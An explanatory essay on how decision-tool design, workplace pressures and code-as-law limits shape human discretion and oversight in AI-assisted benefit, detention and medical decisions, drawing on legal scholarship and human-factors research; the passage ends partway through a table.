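# How Software Design Limits Human Discretion in Automated and AI-Assisted Decisions

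## Decisions, discretion and the ways software limits them

Government agencies, hospitals, insurers and landlords increasingly use software to help decide individual cases. A *decision tool* is software that scores, recommends, drafts or restricts a decision about a case, using fixed rules, statistics or AI. The *operator* is the person who uses the tool and formally makes or approves the decision. The tool's design affects which outcomes operators can choose and how much work it takes to disagree with it. That matters because agencies usually answer worries about automated decisions by pointing out that a person checks each one.

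Nevada's unemployment office is a typical case. People who are refused benefits can appeal, and a referee hears the appeal over Zoom. Google software then compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision to the referee, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The recommendation is to approve, deny or modify the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The referee checks the findings and the law, then makes the ruling. Disappointing accuracy delayed the $2.6 million system, and the state was rolling it out in March 2026, according to Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

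The referee has *discretion*, or room to choose among the outcomes that the rules allow. If an employer and a former employee tell different stories about a dismissal, the rules may allow the referee to believe either one. Formally, the software does not reduce this discretion. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a technology award, states that referees keep full authority over every decision. A referee can therefore *override* the tool, meaning decide differently from its output. The *override rate* is the share of outputs that operators override.

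Whether the referee uses the tool well is a separate matter. *Reasonable use* means giving a tool's output the weight that its reliability and the facts of the case warrant, within the law. The standard applies to how someone decides, so it doesn't require being right every time. A referee who checks the evidence before accepting a draft has used the tool reasonably, even if the draft later proves wrong because a key document never reached the file. Approving a draft without opening the file is not reasonable use, even if the draft is correct.

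Operators therefore also need some idea of how reliable the tool is, and they often lack it. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Michigan uses an AI case reader called MiCARA to look for errors in applications to SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that state officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case incorrectly.

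### Six design devices

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's claim that code regulates behaviour is easiest to see where software leaves the operator no way round it. Many designs are much gentler than that. From strictest to mildest, the main devices are:

- Removing an option. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement took the "release" recommendation out of its risk-assessment software, and Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, cites an estimate that this cut releases by half.
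- A *hard stop*, which blocks an action until the operator changes it, with no way past on the operator's own authority. The Social Security Administration configured its disability-claims software so that examiners could not use one particular rule to direct a determination.
- A *soft stop*, which interrupts the operator but allows the action after a confirmation or a reason. A referee who rejects a draft ruling might have to type a justification, or find a colleague to countersign.
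- A *default*, the outcome that takes effect if the operator changes nothing. In the homelessness service that Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, use as their example, a household goes to an emergency shelter unless a caseworker moves it to scarcer transitional housing.
- The order and display of information. Social Security's software takes examiners through a fixed series of screens, which settles the order in which they consider the evidence.
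- A reminder. MiCARA points out possible inconsistencies before a specialist approves a food-aid case, and the specialist remains free to disregard them.

The boundaries between the listed categories are not always clear. A second signature is a soft stop if colleagues always give it, but close to a hard stop if they often refuse. A reason box that takes twenty minutes to fill in will probably stop an operator who has only fifteen minutes. A draft ruling works much like a default, even when nothing happens until the referee acts, because accepting it takes less writing than replacing it.

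Most of these devices can also either discourage or support independent judgment. If the software requires a written reason only for rejecting its recommendation, agreeing becomes the easier choice. If it requires a reason for accepting, the operator has to look for one and may find that there isn't one. Showing the verdict first encourages the operator to confirm it, while asking first for the operator's own view gives them something to compare it with. The latter is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before accepting advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people relied more over time on formats that gave direct answers, and that this reliance later left them less able to detect even obvious errors.

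### Pressures around the software

The same screen can produce different behaviour in different offices, partly because time per case differs. Nevada officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. But Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, pointed out in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that the five minutes exclude human review, which the agency says adds 10 to 30 minutes. With review included, an appeal that once took three hours is still much faster, but one that once took ten minutes now takes at least fifteen, unless the referee hurries the review.

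Driscoll also argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck" in a process that managers built for speed, and that the referee knows this. The piece is opinion and offers no data on how Nevada's referees behave, but its argument fits Spatola's more general one that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it sensible for an individual employee to defer to the tool. If Spatola is right, the workplace is partly responsible for *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite available evidence against it.

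Targets can also favour one kind of mistake over another. Under a 2025 federal law, most states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or higher will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs. The rate covers overpayments and underpayments. It leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, as States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) noted in its account of why Michigan adopted its case reader. A specialist who ignores a correct flag may therefore cost the state money, whereas one who wrongly denies an application because of a false flag doesn't raise the error rate. This doesn't show that Michigan's specialists deny more people, but a low error rate can't rule it out.

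Managers and scarce resources can also limit how many overrides a caseworker can make. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T decisions. In each period, two households compete for one place, and the default gives it to the worse-off household. An override increases total welfare when the other household would benefit more, but the caseworker should use one only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of keeping it for later.

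The simplest case has two decisions left and one override. The threshold is then (1 − p) × G, where p is the probability that the default is the better choice and G is the average gain from overriding it when it isn't. With two households, p is one half. If G is 10 points of welfare, the threshold is 5, so the caseworker should let the default stand even when an override would certainly gain 4 points. To an observer, the caseworker would seem to agree with the recommendation, despite thinking it is the worse choice.

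The model assumes an ideally rational caseworker, and real caseworkers may ration their disagreement quite differently. Still, the general idea fits records from St. Louis homelessness services, where override rates rose when recent departures freed places and fell when services were congested. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though the authors caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain this.

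### Why an override rate is not enough

If the override rate varies with vacancies and the day of the week, it is a poor measure of how well people use a tool. It also has a more basic problem, which an example can show. Suppose a tool handles 100 cases and gets 10 wrong, which matches the 90% accuracy that Nevada's contract with Google required, according to Driscoll. The operator accepts 6 of the 10 wrong outputs and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones.

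| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 81 | 6 | 87 |
| Operator rejects | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

*Over-reliance* is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the output when it is right, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the operator rejects, here 13 out of 100, or 13%.

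Now take a second operator who rejects all 10 wrong outputs and only 3 right ones. The override rate is again 13%, but over-reliance is zero and under-reliance is about 3%. A third operator might reject 13 right outputs and accept every wrong one, also for an override rate of 13%. In general, if w is the share of outputs that are wrong, O the over-reliance rate and U the under-reliance rate, then:

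override rate = w(1 − O) + (1 − w)U

The left-hand side doesn't determine O and U, even when w is known. Agencies often don't know w until somebody re-examines the cases. Michigan's earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

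The table also shows that an operator's rejections can make decisions worse overall. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong decision, the first operator makes 85 correct decisions (81 + 4), while accepting everything would have produced 90. To improve on that, an operator who catches 4 of the tool's 10 errors has to reject fewer than 4 of the 90 right outputs. This comparison counts all errors equally, which may be a mistake, because preventing four people from wrongly losing benefits could matter more than avoiding nine small overpayments.

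*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment showing that how often people follow a chatbot's suggestions can have little to do with the quality of those suggestions. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group answered unaided. The others saw chatbot suggestions, of which the researchers had set between 53% and 100% to be correct. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly between more and less accurate chatbots. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

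Caseworkers overrode the chatbot around 30% of the time both when it was wrong nearly half the time and when it was never wrong. In the latter case, every override was a mistake. On questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show, accuracy was 38% without help and 18.5% with the wrong suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got only 65% right, compared with 22% for the control group. These caseworkers advise applicants and don't rule on eligibility, and government staff who work only on SNAP might do better.

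The experiment also shows a limit of the two-by-two table. With four or five possible answers, someone can reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong answer, as a Nevada referee could by turning a mistaken denial into a mistaken modification. And someone who accepts a wrong output might have made the same error without the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, which lets researchers tell whether the advice influenced a decision or only matched it. Offices that show the recommendation first have no record of an initial decision to compare with the final one.

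### Three questions for every case

Evaluating a particular design requires evidence on whether behaviour changed, whether decisions improved, and whether justified exceptions were lost. Each question requires different evidence, and a design can do well on one while failing another.

A change in behaviour is usually the easiest thing to establish, by comparing decisions before and after a redesign, or with and without the tool. The estimated halving of releases from immigration detention is evidence of this kind, but by itself it doesn't show whether the additional detentions were correct.

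Judging whether decisions improved requires a defensible account of the right answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two approaches in earlier research. One measures reliance on good and bad outputs separately, and the other checks whether people and AI together do better than people alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) took the second approach with default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who never respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an assistant that supplied citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it, and 24% to 34% faster. This shows that decision tools can help, at least where the operator can check the output against a document.

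An average improvement can hide the loss of justified exceptions, which are cases where it was right to depart from the tool's output or the usual rule. If a redesign prevents twenty careless overrides and three well-founded ones, accuracy rises, but three people are worse off. Their cases are hard to find afterwards because the files record ordinary decisions that agree with the tool. To count them, an agency has to draw a sample of accepted outputs, including denials, and have someone decide those cases again without seeing the recommendation.

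## Code as law, and whether reasonableness can be coded

Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s that software can work much like a legal rule when it limits what people can do. Early writers applied this idea to internet users, and later ones applied it to officials, some of whom now work with software containing rules that no legislature passed. Their debate bears on whether a designer could write a requirement such as "use this tool reasonably" into a program and so guarantee that operators meet it.

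### Software as a kind of rule

Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor, made an early version of the argument in "Lex Informatica" (1998). The title alludes to the *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants developed for trade across borders. Reidenberg argued that the design of networks also sets rules for how information flows, and that technologists write those rules instead of states. A court can enforce a privacy statute only after someone breaks it, whereas a website that never collects visitors' names protects their privacy automatically. Reidenberg therefore wanted policymakers to try to influence technical standards as well as pass laws.

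In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lawrence Lessig placed software in a scheme of four constraints on conduct: law, social norms, markets, and what he calls architecture, meaning people's physical or technical surroundings. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) quotes his example of a neighbour's air-conditioned house that stands empty for the weekend. Trespass law and neighbourliness both give you a reason to stay out, but any penalty comes after you have gone in. The lock, which is part of the architecture, stops you before you enter. Markets also work in advance, since a shop won't hand over an air conditioner until you pay.

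The same four constraints apply to a doctor who tends to prescribe too many tablets. A medical board may discipline the doctor (law), colleagues may disapprove (norms), an insurer may refuse to pay (market), or the ordering screen may reject any quantity above 30 (architecture). One constraint can also replace another. If training fails to change doctors' habits, a hospital can change the screen instead, and a government that can regulate software makers can constrain all the doctors at once.

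Lessig treated software as a type of architecture. Grimmelmann, also a legal scholar, thinks this underestimates it, and identifies three features that together set software apart:

- It is automated. Once the programmer has finished, no person has to apply the rule.
- It is immediate, in that it prevents the forbidden act and doesn't rely on punishment afterwards.
- It is plastic. Programmers can implement almost anything that they can describe precisely.

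Walls and software both act automatically and immediately, but software can draw finer distinctions. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual drinks machine that refuses to serve any customer who has ever shaken another machine, a rule that would be hard to enforce with a physical barrier.

*Regulation by Software*, a post about the paper on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, reports an objection from Dan Simon and other online commenters. They argue that if every designed object regulates behaviour, it isn't very useful to observe that software does too. I think software's plasticity largely answers this. Unlike a toothpick, an ordering screen can apply one limit to new patients and another to patients with cancer.

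For decision tools, the most important consequence is that people can't disobey the software and argue their case later. A driver who speeds to a hospital can explain the emergency to a judge, and the judge can decide that it matters. Software has to allow or refuse an action when someone attempts it, using only the facts its programmer treated as relevant. If the programmer later agrees that a case deserved an exception, changing the software helps only future cases.

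People can also ignore legal rules in ways they can't ignore software. Courts act when somebody complains, so two parties who are happy with an informal arrangement can keep it, whatever the law's default. A program applies its rule every time, and the parties then have to undo the result. Grimmelmann adds that the programmer may never learn that a rule fits badly. Unlike a judge, who hears from the people who want exceptions, the programmer may see only that the rule ran.

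Grimmelmann concedes that people can hack or evade software, and limits the argument to software that does constrain them. In offices, this concession is larger than it seems, because the people the software constrains often enter the facts it relies on.

### From internet users to officials

Research on officials' discretion long predates this debate. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Their caseloads are too large and their goals are vague or conflicting, so they develop routines and shortcuts to cope. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy the public receives. On this view, discretion comes partly from working conditions, so a more detailed statute can't by itself remove it.

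Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers had changed such work in the Netherlands. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the client and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official fills in a form on a computer, which determines much of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, while the staff maintain it, answer questions and deal with exceptions. Dutch traffic fines had reached this last stage. A camera photographed the speeding car, and the system found the owner and issued the fine. Nevada's appeals tool, which gives a referee a recommendation, is closer to the screen-level type.

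Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to the people who design the systems and turn statutes into code. A later chapter by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, in *Automated Discretion in public bureaucracies*, opens with the film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which an assessment finds a carpenter fit for work after a heart attack, even though his doctor won't let him return.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) gave detailed American evidence that designers make policy, often without meaning to. Before the article appeared, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a comment that called the new field "Law as Code", reversing Lessig's slogan "code is law". Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to handle Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and other benefits. State programmers translated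 policy into tables of conditions and results, and a contractor built the software that applied them.

By April 2007, more than 900 incorrect rules had been coded into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some errors favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

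Citron's explanation is that programmers have to interpret policy to code it, and many of them know little about it. Federal rules at the time limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. That would create a new, harsher rule for everyone in the state without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

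An omission can have the same effect. In 2005 the menu in Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Caseworkers couldn't correct this, because people had no other way to apply. It was a hard stop in the earlier sense, though nobody seems to have intended it. The state agreed to add the option only after a lawsuit and a settlement. Removing "release" from the US immigration detention software was much more deliberate, but it also settled a question for every officer at once.

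The need to automate can affect policy before anyone writes it. Citron cites Rochelle Hahn of Massachusetts Legal Services, who said that IT specialists there had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, makes a more general version of the argument, about laws that require designers to build legal requirements into their products. One such law is the EU requirement that certain AI systems be designed so that people can oversee them. These requirements are worded broadly, so designers have to decide what they mean before they can comply. Almada argues that coding the law therefore makes room for arbitrary decisions by designers, who don't have to follow the procedures that bind a legislature. Some scholars hope that it will prevent arbitrary decisions by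 administrators.

Designers' choices can also last a long time. Judges and officials can reinterpret a decades-old statute as circumstances change, but software preserves one reading of it until somebody pays to change the code. Almada notes that by then the people who understood the system may have retired or died.

These examples support the claim that discretion moves to designers, but operators keep some of it when they choose what to enter. While Colorado's programmers were slow to fix the wrong rules, eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get round them. Florida's caseworkers interview applicants and decide whether their circumstances amount to a "hardship", then enter the answer. Grimmelmann argued that software leaves no discretion in finding the facts, because it is "automated all the way down". That holds for a password check, but not for a benefits system that depends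 on a caseworker's description of a family. Discretion over data entry is harder to supervise than an open override, because the file afterwards shows an ordinary case that followed the rules.

Citron chose systems that had failed, so we can't use the article to estimate how often programmers distort policy. Code is also easier to correct than the office routines Lipsky described. If a thousand caseworkers each misunderstand a rule slightly differently, an agency has to retrain all of them, but it only has to correct a wrong line in a table once.

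### Whether code is replacing law

Roger Brownsword, a legal theorist, uses the term *technological management* for measures that make breaking a rule impossible, or nearly so. In his standard example, a golf club can forbid players to drive carts off the path and penalise those who do, or it can buy carts with GPS controls that prevent it. Players can consider whether the rule is fair and decide whether to obey it, but the GPS controls remove that decision. Brownsword concludes that the message to players is no longer normative, because it concerns what they can do rather than what they ought to do. William Lucy, another theorist in this group, has even written of the "death of law".

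In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) accept much of this. They agree that a norm guides people only while disobedience remains a practical option, so the cart doesn't guide its driver. But the law can still direct the person who decides where the cart may go, so legal guidance shifts from the players to whoever is responsible for the settings. Brownsword also notices this shift towards designers and regulators, but Ződi and Bódig consider it misleading to call such measures non-normative altogether, because any regulation is normative for some people and non-normative for others.

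Ződi and Bódig also argue that the change is less new than it seems. The legal theorists base their picture of law on fields such as contract and criminal law, where people have much freedom in how they comply and courts settle disputes afterwards. Modern states also produce huge numbers of detailed instructions, such as which fire alarm a building must have. Such regulations spread widely in the 1960s and 1970s, and many convert easily into checklists and then into software. They therefore see code as a further step in a long development, and call the idea that it will take over regulation "premature at best".

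Their reply works well for the law as a whole but less well for the individual applicant. When Florida's form shut out relatives, the agency remained subject to state law and applicants could sue it, which fits the reply. But a caseworker with a paper form could have accepted the application on the first day, whereas with the online form, acceptance depended on a court case. Ződi and Bódig acknowledge some of the risk. They expect courts to lose some influence where software prevents disputes from arising, and they doubt that public authorities will always have the money and expertise to keep control.

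Most decision tools leave the operator free to disagree. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes a spectrum from documents with helpful digital labels to laws that a computer enforces automatically. Even tools at the mild end can affect what the law means in practice. For example, a benefits calculator has no legal authority, but people may treat its answer as legally accurate even when it is wrong.

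### What it costs to turn a standard into rules

A *rule* fixes its content in advance, such as a limit of 30 tablets per prescription, while a *standard*, such as "a reasonable quantity", leaves the content to judgment in each case. A requirement to use a decision tool reasonably is a standard. Grimmelmann argues that software can apply only rules, because a programmer decides beforehand how it will respond to every possible input. To code a standard, a designer would therefore have to replace it with rules that give the same answers.

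The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between rules and standards in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992). Rules cost more to write than standards because somebody has to work out the answers in advance, but they cost less to apply because nobody has to work out the answer again in each case. Rules therefore make most sense where similar cases come up often.

A simplified version of the comparison is easy to write down. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the saving each time somebody applies it, and e the average extra cost per case of the mistakes it causes. Over n cases, the rule is worth writing if

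n × (s − e) > F

Suppose F is $200,000 and s is $20. If the rule causes no extra mistakes, it pays for itself after 10,000 cases. If its extra mistakes cost an average of $15 per case, it takes 40,000 cases. If they cost $20 or more, the rule never pays for itself.

Software makes rules more attractive because applying them to one more case costs almost nothing. It can also handle far more exceptions than a person could remember, which reduces e, though each exception adds to F. This analysis shows only that the last few exceptions may cost more than they are worth, not that a standard becomes impossible to code beyond some point.

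Colorado's wrong rules show that translating rules into code is difficult and that agencies do it badly, but the state could find and correct the errors. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) raises a more mathematical objection, that there are limits to how far anyone can verify claims that code is correct. Alan Turing proved, for example, that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. This rules out one method for all programs, but programmers can still prove that a particular program does what its specification requires. The harder problem is writing the specification, which would have to state what is reasonable.

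### Cases that nobody has settled

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general terms have an "open texture", meaning they apply clearly to familiar cases and unclearly at the edges. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart said lawmakers can't remove this doubt beforehand because they don't know every combination of facts that will arise and haven't decided how far their aims should go. In the park example, they haven't had to choose between quiet and the pleasure of the children who use the park before a case like the toy car arises.

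Hart's second reason is the more serious one for a designer, because better data might supply missing facts but not a choice that nobody has made. Almada's modern example is software that removes hate speech from social media. Whether a removal is correct depends on whether the post was a joke or a protest, and on what society currently accepts, which may change after the software is designed.

Hildebrandt builds on Hart's idea and argues that legal language is stronger because words such as "reasonableness" allow competing interpretations. When something unexpected happens, the parties to a contract can argue about what a reasonable reading now requires, and an independent court decides and gives its reasons. Writing a rule as code means removing that ambiguity in advance. Hildebrandt says that code therefore "freezes the future", because it can't adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw,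 and "scales the past", because it applies old decisions to a growing number of new cases.

In her view, machine learning doesn't solve this. Nobody can train a system on data from the future, and people change their behaviour once they know how a system treats them. A system that flags benefit fraud also needs a threshold, which somebody has to set in advance.

An agency could keep its coded rules and let people appeal unreasonable results. Hildebrandt regards such appeals as necessary, but notes that they bring the ambiguity back. The reasonableness standard would then apply on appeal rather than in the code. She also warns that appeals might become so numerous that legislatures would restrict them, though her chapter offers no figures to support this prediction.

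These arguments do show that a program can't guarantee a reasonable decision if it relies on a finite list of conditions fixed in advance. A case can always arise with a relevant feature that isn't on the list, and the program can't respond to it. No budget could rule this out. But the arguments don't show how common such cases are. Hart thought that most cases fall in the clear centre of a rule, so a tablet limit with a few exceptions could give the right answer nearly all the time.

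### Machine-made directives and language models

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in "The Death of Rules and Standards" (2017) that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would set a general objective, such as an acceptable balance between road safety and travel time. A machine would then use data to work out what that objective requires in each situation, and send the person concerned a specific instruction. For example, a driver would receive a speed limit based on the road, the weather and the time of day, instead of a fixed limit or an instruction to drive carefully. These instructions, which Casey and Niblett call "microdirectives", would be as clear as rules to the people who receive them and could fit the circumstances as well as a standard does.

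The proposal answers Kaplow's cost problem well, since a machine would write the exceptions, but it answers Hart less well, because the legislature would still have to say how many minutes of travel time are worth a given risk of injury. For benefits or medical care, it would have to weigh things that are much harder to compare. A vague objective would leave the choice to whoever programs the machine. Even with a perfect objective, a prediction from past data is only probably right, so Casey and Niblett's method could make reasonable decisions more common but could not guarantee that any particular decision is reasonable.

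Language models weaken the sceptics' case in a different way. Hildebrandt and Grimmelmann both assumed that a programmer must define terms and list relevant facts beforehand. Grimmelmann also wrote in 2005 that computers had great difficulty with ordinary language, which is no longer true. Given the phrase "a reasonable quantity" and a patient's notes, a current model can respond to a detail that no designer anticipated, so the objection about finite lists doesn't apply to it in the same form.

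In exchange, the designer gives up knowledge of the rule. Grimmelmann anticipated this with the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its program fully determined each move, yet nobody, including the people who built it, could state the rule it followed. A language model that judges reasonableness has the same drawback. An agency can test the model on thousands of cases and measure how often experts agree with it, but can't read the model's standard to confirm that it is right.

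If a designer uses explicit rules, the agency can be sure what the software will do, but not that the result will be reasonable in a case nobody foresaw. A language model may well produce a reasonable result in such a case, but the agency has only the model's track record to rely on. Even an excellent track record, better than that of the officials the model assists, shows only that a reasonable result is likely.

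### What a program can observe

The arguments so far concern whether the decision itself is reasonable. Reasonable use of discretion also depends on how the operator reached the decision. Software can check that the operator entered a reason, but not that the operator thought about the case.

Suppose two referees receive the same draft ruling. One reads the file, agrees with the draft and types "employer's account consistent with the documents". The other types the same words without opening the file. A program that receives only the text must accept both entries or reject both. A more capable language model wouldn't change this, because the text doesn't show whether the referee read the file.

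A designer can collect more evidence by having the program record whether the referee opened the file and for how long, or present a question, generated by a language model, that is hard to answer without having read the file. These measures make careless approval harder and may be well worth having, but a referee can leave the file open while doing something else or get the answer from another tool.

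To illustrate how much such a check might achieve, suppose that 70% of referees study the file. Suppose also that a language model reviews their reasons and passes 95% of the referees who studied it and 40% of those who didn't. Out of 1,000 referees, 665 careful ones and 120 careless ones would pass. Careful referees would then make up about 85% of those who pass (665 of 785), up from 70% of all referees.

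Now suppose the careless referees learn what the model accepts, or ask another model to write their reasons, and also pass 95% of the time. The share returns to 70%, and the check no longer provides any evidence. Hildebrandt mentions this general effect, which economists call Goodhart's law: a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. An agency would therefore have to keep testing its check, even if it worked at first.

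The argument from observation also applies to "guarantee", however sophisticated the software is. But a program can guarantee facts about its own records, for example that nobody submits a ruling with the reason box empty, or that no single order exceeds 30 tablets. Those guarantees are useful where the rule itself is what matters. They don't cover what happens outside the program, as Colorado's fictitious entries show, and a doctor who wants 60 tablets may place two orders unless the software adds them up.

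An agency could also avoid careless use of the tool by automating the decision entirely, but then nobody would review the output. The agency would still have to show that the decisions themselves were reasonable.

### Law offers no guarantee either

A defender of coded limits can fairly reply that law has never guaranteed reasonable conduct. On Ződi and Bódig's account, it can't, because legal norms work by guiding people who are able to disobey them. The officials Lipsky studied made much of their own policy even though they worked under detailed statutes. And a human supervisor, like a program, can't know what a referee is thinking.

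Hearings do not ensure accuracy either. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare payments. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw soon called for quality-assurance systems in government agencies, arguing that fair hearings would not be enough to make decisions accurate. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, which makes a hearing less likely to correct the computer's errors.

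The reply succeeds against anyone who rejects coded limits merely because they are imperfect. It doesn't support an agency's or vendor's promise of reasonable use by design, because the failures of one method don't make another reliable. A careless official usually harms only the people in their own caseload, while a wrong rule in a state's software affects every applicant it applies to. Software with fixed rules also can't consider an argument that nobody had thought of when the law was written, as a court can.

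How often people get that second chance matters a great deal. Some Medicaid payment systems automatically pay for ten services when a provider claims twelve, without checking for exceptional circumstances, and leave the provider to ask for a review. A clinic with a billing department may do so routinely, but a patient who loses coverage may not know there is anything to contest. Citron found that people in Colorado couldn't readily tell whether a refusal came from a wrong fact or a wrong rule. She suspects that the system's invalid rules might have stayed hidden if it had failed less badly.

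## What human-factors research says about people who supervise automation

People discovered Colorado's wrong rules partly because the system failed so badly. When a system rarely fails, organisations usually rely on the operator to notice when it does. Researchers in *human factors*, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades testing how well operators do this. Most of their early evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, where a mistake often becomes apparent within minutes, while a mistake in a benefits office may never be noticed.

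### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the field's best-known paper, is about chemical plants and similar processes in which a computer does the routine control and a person stands by. Bainbridge observed that designers automate such plants because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong.

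Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without practice, and because an operator who has only been watching doesn't know the plant's current state in detail. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. There is no time for this in an emergency, when the operator probably needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

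Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A referee can fill in a reason box just as inattentively.

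Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who stays alert. If a company installed the computer because it decides better than a person, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should reject its decisions. She called monitoring such a computer an "impossible task". She suggested regular hands-on practice, simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed people can follow, even when other methods are more efficient. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

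Not all of this research applies to decisions about individual cases. The half-hour limit matters less for a referee, who gets a new file every hour and isn't watching a still screen. Loss of skill probably matters more. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of endoscopists who had become used to software that points out precancerous growths. When they worked without it, they found a growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before the software arrived, according to *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, an article by the pharmacy software maker Dovetail. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

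### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, and *disuse* is under-reliance. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse, so an operator's over-reliance or under-reliance may result from decisions made by designers or managers.

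Disuse commonly comes from false alarms, often because the designer has ignored how rare the problem is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, it will signal 10 real faults and about 100 false ones. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will also ignore the real faults. Hospital staff call this problem alert fatigue.

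People may also reject automation because they want to keep their skills or their standing. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Stages and levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. In the middle, it suggests one option, or carries out its suggestion if the person approves. A little higher, it acts unless the person objects in time, and at the top it acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out in 2000 that a designer can automate each stage of a task to a different level. The stages they distinguished were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

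Three of the systems described earlier look quite different on this scheme:

| Stage | Nevada's appeals tool | Michigan's MiCARA | Dutch speeding fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Referee holds the hearing | Applicant and staff supply the file | Camera photographs the car |
| Analysing it | Software compares the transcript with law and past cases | Software flags possible inconsistencies | Software finds the owner |
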